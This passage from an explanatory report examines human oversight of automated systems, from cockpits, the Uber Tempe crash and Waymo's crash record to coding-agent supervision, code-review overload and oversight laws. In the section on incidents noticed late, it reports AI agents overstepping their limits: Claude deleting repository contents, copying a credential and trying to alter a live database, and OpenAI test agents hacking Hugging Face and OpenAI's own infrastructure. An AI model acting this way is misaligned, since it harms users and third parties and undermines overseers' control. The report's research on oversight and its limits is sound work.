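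AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the study concluded nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA won't reconsider until cockpits have automatic backups and systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats.

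The conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, which seems right when flying with two pilots is already very safe. It doesn't establish that flying with one is unsafe. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, claims that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs to protect, but the risks it lists are real, including fatigue, sudden illness and small problems that grow into errors because nobody else notices them.

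Pilots' errors can also be correlated, which makes a second pilot less useful as a check. On Air France 447, two pilots, later joined by a third, looked at the same confusing instruments, and none identified the stall in time.

### The Tempe crash

People supervising automation have much less time to intervene in a car than in an aircraft. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat as the human on the loop.

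The US National Transportation Safety Board's official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 100 metres away (Fortune, 2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

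Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The car sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

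The operator had been looking down towards the centre console. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that she had put her phone there. She looked up about a second before impact. The street was lit and the road was dry, and NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fatigue from one long watch is a poor explanation, because NTSB reports that she had been driving for only 19 minutes, and Bainbridge gives half an hour as the limit of effective watching.

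The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, improving the software would have prevented this death more reliably than telling the operator to concentrate.

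Investigators can explain how a team failed, often to the fraction of a second, because vehicles record so much. But they usually start work only after something has gone wrong, so accident reports can't show how often teams succeed, such as when a bored operator looks up in time. To measure that, researchers have to compare the number of crashes with all the miles driven.

### Cars that a driver must supervise

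Many ordinary cars can now steer, brake and keep their distance while the driver watches. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city, and needs no driver.

Partial automation gives the driver the job that Bainbridge considered impossible, and regulators have found the problems she predicted. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished reviewing 956 Tesla crashes in which drivers had allegedly been using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do.

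These numbers don't include crashes that Autopilot prevented. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made a fairer comparison in 2024, using crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. It found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation to simpler safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, prevented more crashes. That year it also rated 14 partial automation systems on their safeguards for keeping drivers attentive, and gave 11 of the systems its lowest grade.

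Automatic emergency braking also forms a team with the driver, but here the person drives and the machine watches for rare emergencies, reacting in a fraction of a second. The person stays alert because the car would otherwise leave the road. This division of work suits the abilities of people and machines better than asking the person to watch the machine.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest published record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its latest analysis, published in September 2026, covers 271 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of fault.

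In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison with older data. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about Level 4 cars, and removed duplicates and incidents that didn't count, such as a parking gate hitting a car. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the count against Waymo, and were left with 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

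| | IIHS researchers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Crashes a person would report, per million miles | Waymo 1.28, people 4.06 | – |
| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo 0.28, people 1.49 | Waymo 0.67, people 3.77 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 81% | 82% |

The injury rates differ between the two columns because the analyses count injuries differently, so only the reductions are comparable. Waymo's rate for all crashes that a person would report was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75). Waymo cars were also far less likely to run into the car in front, though this happened only twice.

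Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on only two crashes. The overall result hardly changes when the human rates are weighted by where Waymo drove, which was mostly in Phoenix, where people crash more often than in San Francisco. With that weighting, people would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance, three times Waymo's 64.

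### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo calls its data "unequivocal", which is too strong. The company produced the newer analysis itself, and the IIHS researchers relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. Two of the IIHS researchers had also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such studies. Still, the IIHS researchers used a different method and reached a similar result, which makes a large error less likely.

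Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people never report. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this correction at 32 per cent. Without it, the human rate would fall to between 2.6 and 2.9, which is still about four times Waymo's. Other differences are harder to correct for. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and that the cities get almost no snow. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, where crashes injure fewer people.

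Waymo's cars also often drive empty. They had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a benefit if the cars replace other traffic, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic. The empty driving also weakens Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury, because some of those empty miles might not have been driven without robotaxis.

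A more basic dispute is over which drivers to compare robotaxis with. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have ridden with an average driver, so the average is a sensible standard for judging the effect on a city, though less suitable for judging whether the software drives as well as it should. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summaries like Waymo's can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, such as embarrassing traffic jams.

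It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. But Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

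The results also apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a rival, stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies publish few or no mileage figures. IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

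### The people who advise the car

Waymo employs remote staff to advise its cars, and in a 2024 post called *Fleet response* it compares them to a friend the car can phone. When a car meets a confusing scene, such as an unusual road closure, it can send them a question along with its camera images. The person who answers might say which lane is open or suggest a path. According to Waymo, the software keeps control of the car throughout and can reject the advice. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, therefore define the service as having no human driver, either in the car or remotely.

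This is a limited form of deferral, in which the machine sends a person a question but still makes the decision. It avoids the worst of Bainbridge's problems, because the staff don't have to watch uneventful journeys or take control within a second. But a person can help only if the car registers its own uncertainty. The software in Tempe repeatedly changed how it classified what it detected, but this never triggered a slowdown or a request for help.

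Nobody has published crash rates for Waymo's cars with and without remote advice, so the advice's contribution to safety is unknown. The federal crash records don't distinguish between a remote worker who gives advice and one who steers. The published comparisons also don't include a human-AI team in which an attentive person supervises the same software from the driver's seat. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets they serve, but they can't show whether a supervising driver would make those cars safer still.

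## How people supervise AI agents in daily use

Unlike a robotaxi passenger, a person who uses an AI agent can usually choose how closely to supervise it. She can stay in the loop and approve each action, stay on the loop and interrupt when something looks wrong, or start the agent and leave it unattended. Usage records show what people choose when no researcher or regulator decides for them.

Most of these records come from software development, where agents first came into wide use. A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. Programmers can test code before they release it and undo many bad changes, so they can watch an agent less closely than a surgeon could. But an agent with access to a company's live database can do permanent damage.

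### What Anthropic's usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Some came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came through its API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products, and there the researchers could analyse only single actions. Because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations, the researchers had Claude classify how complex each task was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

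By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used it in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with around 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

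Anthropic believes that as people gain experience with agents, they move from approving each step to monitoring the work. A beginner who checks every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company's own staff seem to fit this account. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

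Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It offered the user a choice of approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. The theory of assistance games would predict this pattern, since a machine that is unsure what someone wants benefits from asking. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions, so the pattern isn't evidence that Claude reasons as the theory describes. The company also acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments.

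Businesses that used the API involved people less as the work got harder. A person took part in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. The figure across all tasks was 73 per cent, which includes involvement that fell short of approving the action. It is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Only 0.8 per cent of actions looked irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million.

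### Approval fatigue

A user may approve every action an agent takes without checking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests. Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests.

The 93 per cent figure can't show how many users are tired, because a careful user would also accept 93 of every 100 requests if 93 were harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that how closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure and how much harm an action could do. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only reflect fatigue.

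Problem reports give a better idea of how approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the agent had asked permission by showing a command but not its effect on the files, which makes a request hard to judge even for an alert user. These are only the cases that people reported, so they can't show how often auto-approval goes wrong.

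People also approve actions they should refuse, even when they know that supervision is their job. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

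### Monitoring or inattention

A less comforting explanation for Anthropic's figures is that experienced users have stopped checking. This is plausible because research on vigilance has found that people check a machine less once it has performed consistently. The company's main evidence against this explanation is that interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. A beginner who dislikes an action can refuse permission, while a user with auto-approval on has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even as people stop the agent less often overall. The rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt less often per action. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In 17 per cent of them, Claude Code was slow, stuck or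 doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already got enough help.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings encourage beginners to approve each step.

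Users who interrupt an agent equally often can differ widely in how many mistakes they stop. Suppose two users each supervise 1,000 turns, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 turns, a rate of 9 per cent. One watches closely and stops nine of the ten mistakes. The other interrupts only when she gets impatient or changes her mind, and stops about one by luck.

To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know which actions a user should have stopped. Independent experts could review a random sample of old sessions, mark those actions, and count how many the user stopped in time. A company could also plant harmless mistakes and see who notices, as researchers did with wrong diagnoses in the trial with doctors in Pakistan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how users' acceptance rates change as they tire. If users accept more requests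 at the end of a long day, and the requests are no safer than in the morning, inattention is the likely reason.

Code review offers some evidence of how people supervise agents. To change a shared program, a programmer or an agent submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change is accepted. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human programmers' work fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

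Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had good reason to approve more would still inspect the code as thoroughly. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, since a thorough reviewer also writes fewer when there is less to correct. The researchers found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly changed with calendar time, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. However, reviewers might also have learned with experience to give agents better instructions. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that better code would justify the extra approvals.

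### What the person contributes

Whether less supervision matters depends on what the person was contributing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. As in the Minecraft study, they mainly contributed knowledge of the goal.

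Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, which can differ from programming skill. An accountant who has never written code counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow. Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded, and a success counted as "verified" only if the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation of the result.

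Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time. Competence accounted for most of the benefit, and deep expertise added only a little more. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than everybody else, at 34 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

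Part of the expertise gap may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Claude rated users' expertise partly on what they asked it to verify. A user who asks for tests is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, and those tests also provide the evidence needed to count a success as "verified". On a looser measure, which includes partial success and doesn't require such evidence, the success rate was 77 per cent for novices and 91 to 92 per cent for intermediate users and above, a smaller but still clear gap. Anthropic compared similar tasks from the same month, but it couldn't assign expertise at random. The study also didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show synergy.

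Experts also let the agent do more between messages. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This supports Anthropic's more favourable reading, since experts were the people best able to spot a mistake. More actions per message would also reduce the number of interruptions per action, for the reason given earlier.

Independent data suggest that people do much of their supervision after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use. These developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. That is far above Anthropic's 9 per cent because it includes complaints about finished work. Checking the work after it is finished is fine if the agent has written bad code, but too late if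 it has deleted the only copy of a file.

People also intervene in work at the research frontier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents used by the company's own researchers. Over six months, the researchers intervened at least once in slightly more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering. But an intervention may only mean that the researcher changed her mind, and nobody tested whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

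Both companies are measuring their own products. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company met its goal of an automated "research intern" by its own metrics. OpenAI's intervention figure makes its agents look less independent, so it is somewhat more believable than a flattering figure would be, though the company may also want to reassure people that humans remain in control. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would make its product slower to use. The argument may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because only the companies hold the full records.

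### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Users' growing trust in an agent would be some evidence that the agent deserved it if they could tell how well they were working with it. A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives reason to doubt that they can. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average listed 246 real tasks. The researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each one.

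The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95 per cent interval, 2 to 39). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. The trial did not test AI working alone, although Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that an agent on its own could often get the main part of a task right while leaving out tests and documentation.

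The developers knew their projects unusually well, so an AI had less to add, and the tools they used date from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now seemed to cut task time by 18 per cent among developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent among new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones, so both included zero.

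METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true gain is probably larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

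Surveys avoid this problem but rely on self-assessment, which the first trial called into question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The newer agents probably save time. But if developers can misjudge whether an agent saves them time, which they experience directly, they could also misjudge how many of its mistakes they catch.

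### When there is more code than people can review

Even attentive people can run out of time to review AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output. The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

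Because the number of active developers grew too, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

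The percentages don't show the large growth in the total. The table therefore converts them into numbers of pull requests for every 100 that developers submitted in early 2025, assuming the earlier percentages applied then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

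Reviewers did more work than before, including more reviews with comments, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of how much code they can think about.

Reviewers' overload from too much AI-written code explains these records better than a special complacency about AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance. Reviewers therefore gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code.

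The thinner review did no obvious harm. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody will understand well enough to repair in two years, or a rare security hole that nobody has found yet. The company was also keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms may see smaller gains and less strain on reviewers.

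Open-source projects show some of the same strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents explain at most part of the difference between these contributors and others.

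Running several agents at once makes live supervision even harder. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. A researcher with an average share would have to follow about 25 hours of agent activity in an eight-hour day, on top of her own work. She can't watch all of it, but she can check results or watch a few important steps.

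### Incidents that people noticed late

Most recorded mistakes are fairly small. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude took more initiative than its user intended. In separate cases, Claude deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time, an employee had given the agent a task and could at least look at what it had done.

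Developers also run agents in tests and in training, often in large numbers and with no user waiting for the result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

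Nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack in time to stop it, and the victim made it public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. OpenAI reports that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Asking a person to approve each action would hardly have been practical at that scale. If each of the 1,200 agents took one action a minute and each check took ten seconds, 200 people would have had to work without a break. OpenAI instead tightened the restrictions on its research systems and extended its monitoring. Restrictions can hold even while everyone is asleep. Monitoring can shorten a week's delay if somebody is ready to act on a warning, but somebody also has to notice when the monitoring fails, as Bainbridge pointed out about alarms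 in industrial plants.

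## Laws and military rules that require a person

Lawmakers and defence ministries increasingly require a person to take part in certain decisions, so employers, hospitals and armies have less freedom than programmers usually do to decide how closely to watch an AI agent. The rules differ in what the required person must be able to do, and hardly any require evidence that this person improves the result.

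### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets many of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education and migration, and AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices. Human oversight is one of the requirements, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its current wording.

Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

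A system that acts by itself can comply without a human in the loop if somebody watches it and can stop it, as long as the oversight suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive the second check for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because two people who study the same blurry image together are likely to make the same mistake.

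Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a course on evaluating AI output critically. The article also does not define "effectively". For example, it does not set a share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and migration, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls stand-alone systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems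 already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Aircraft and cars mostly fall outside Article 14 because they have their own safety laws, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group. Officials who write new rules for AI in aircraft must take the Act's requirements into account, but Article 14 doesn't bind the manufacturers directly.

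### California's rule on firing people

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, it forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and whom to contact about the decision.

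The person may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used or with other evidence, such as witness interviews, which is a very different check. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her scanning rate has halved. A manager who rereads the scanning log will find that the rate did halve and may treat this as confirmation, although he has counted the same evidence twice. If he talked to her, he might learn that her scanner was broken.

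National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* says that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and that the courts will probably have to. An employer sued over a firing in which it used such a system has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can also award damages.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have required employers to warn employees and job applicants in advance. According to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*, he objected that this would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 law requires human review only for discipline and firing, and notice only after the employer has decided. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, said in a California State Senate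 press release that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". The law also bars employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer whether an employee belongs to a legally protected group, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

It takes evidence to know whether a reviewer gives people that control, and the legal scholar Ben Green thinks lawmakers have mostly assumed the answer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green sorted 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world into three approaches.

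| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law | An agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stress the person's discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

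The evidence he cites shows people both trusting algorithms too much, which is called automation bias, and overriding them badly. Police in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

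Green also finds some of the legal reasoning circular. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to consult one that may never change any.

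Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the employee who reviews the output. He argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Developers would test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject it. One of Green's models is a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance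 technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

Green's proposal would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it to people. In the remaining cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless tests showed that it helped them.

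### Replies to Green

Green's evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails. He notes that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The endoscopists and Swedish radiologists in later studies also did well. These cases count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they are consistent with his proposal, since an agency with such results could present them as its evidence.

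Rare disasters are a harder problem for him. A test of ordinary size will probably contain none, so an agency could hardly prove that its reviewers would catch one. Planting errors in the test would help, though reviewers who expect a test may look harder than usual. A sensible compromise would let agencies keep a reviewer as an untested precaution, but not cite that reviewer as a reason the system is safe enough to use.

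*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, gives two reasons for human oversight that don't depend on accuracy. An AI has no legal liability, so assigning a person to oversee it gives the public someone to hold accountable. A person can also show empathy and consider individual circumstances. The article finds that the Act acknowledges these aims but only partly puts them into practice.

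The need for appeals is a related reason to require a person. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to argue that the rule itself is wrong for her case, and applying the rule more consistently doesn't address that argument. Many data protection laws therefore let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the work on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask. That is a good argument for making appeals easier and faster, but it doesn't remove the reason for having them.

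The argument from dignity is that a person facing prison or the loss of a child is owed a decision by somebody who understands what that loss means. Even a perfectly accurate program wouldn't meet this demand. Green accepts much of this argument, since he thinks ethical and contextual decisions need human judgment. People will disagree about how much accuracy to give up for dignity, and a patient waiting for a scan result may not want to give up any.

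For all these reasons, the person needs the time, information and authority to decide differently. An official who approves 300 recommendations an hour spends 12 seconds on each applicant, which is too little time for a fair hearing or for anyone to fairly hold the official responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this unfairness in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Air France 447 crash, where public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their job.

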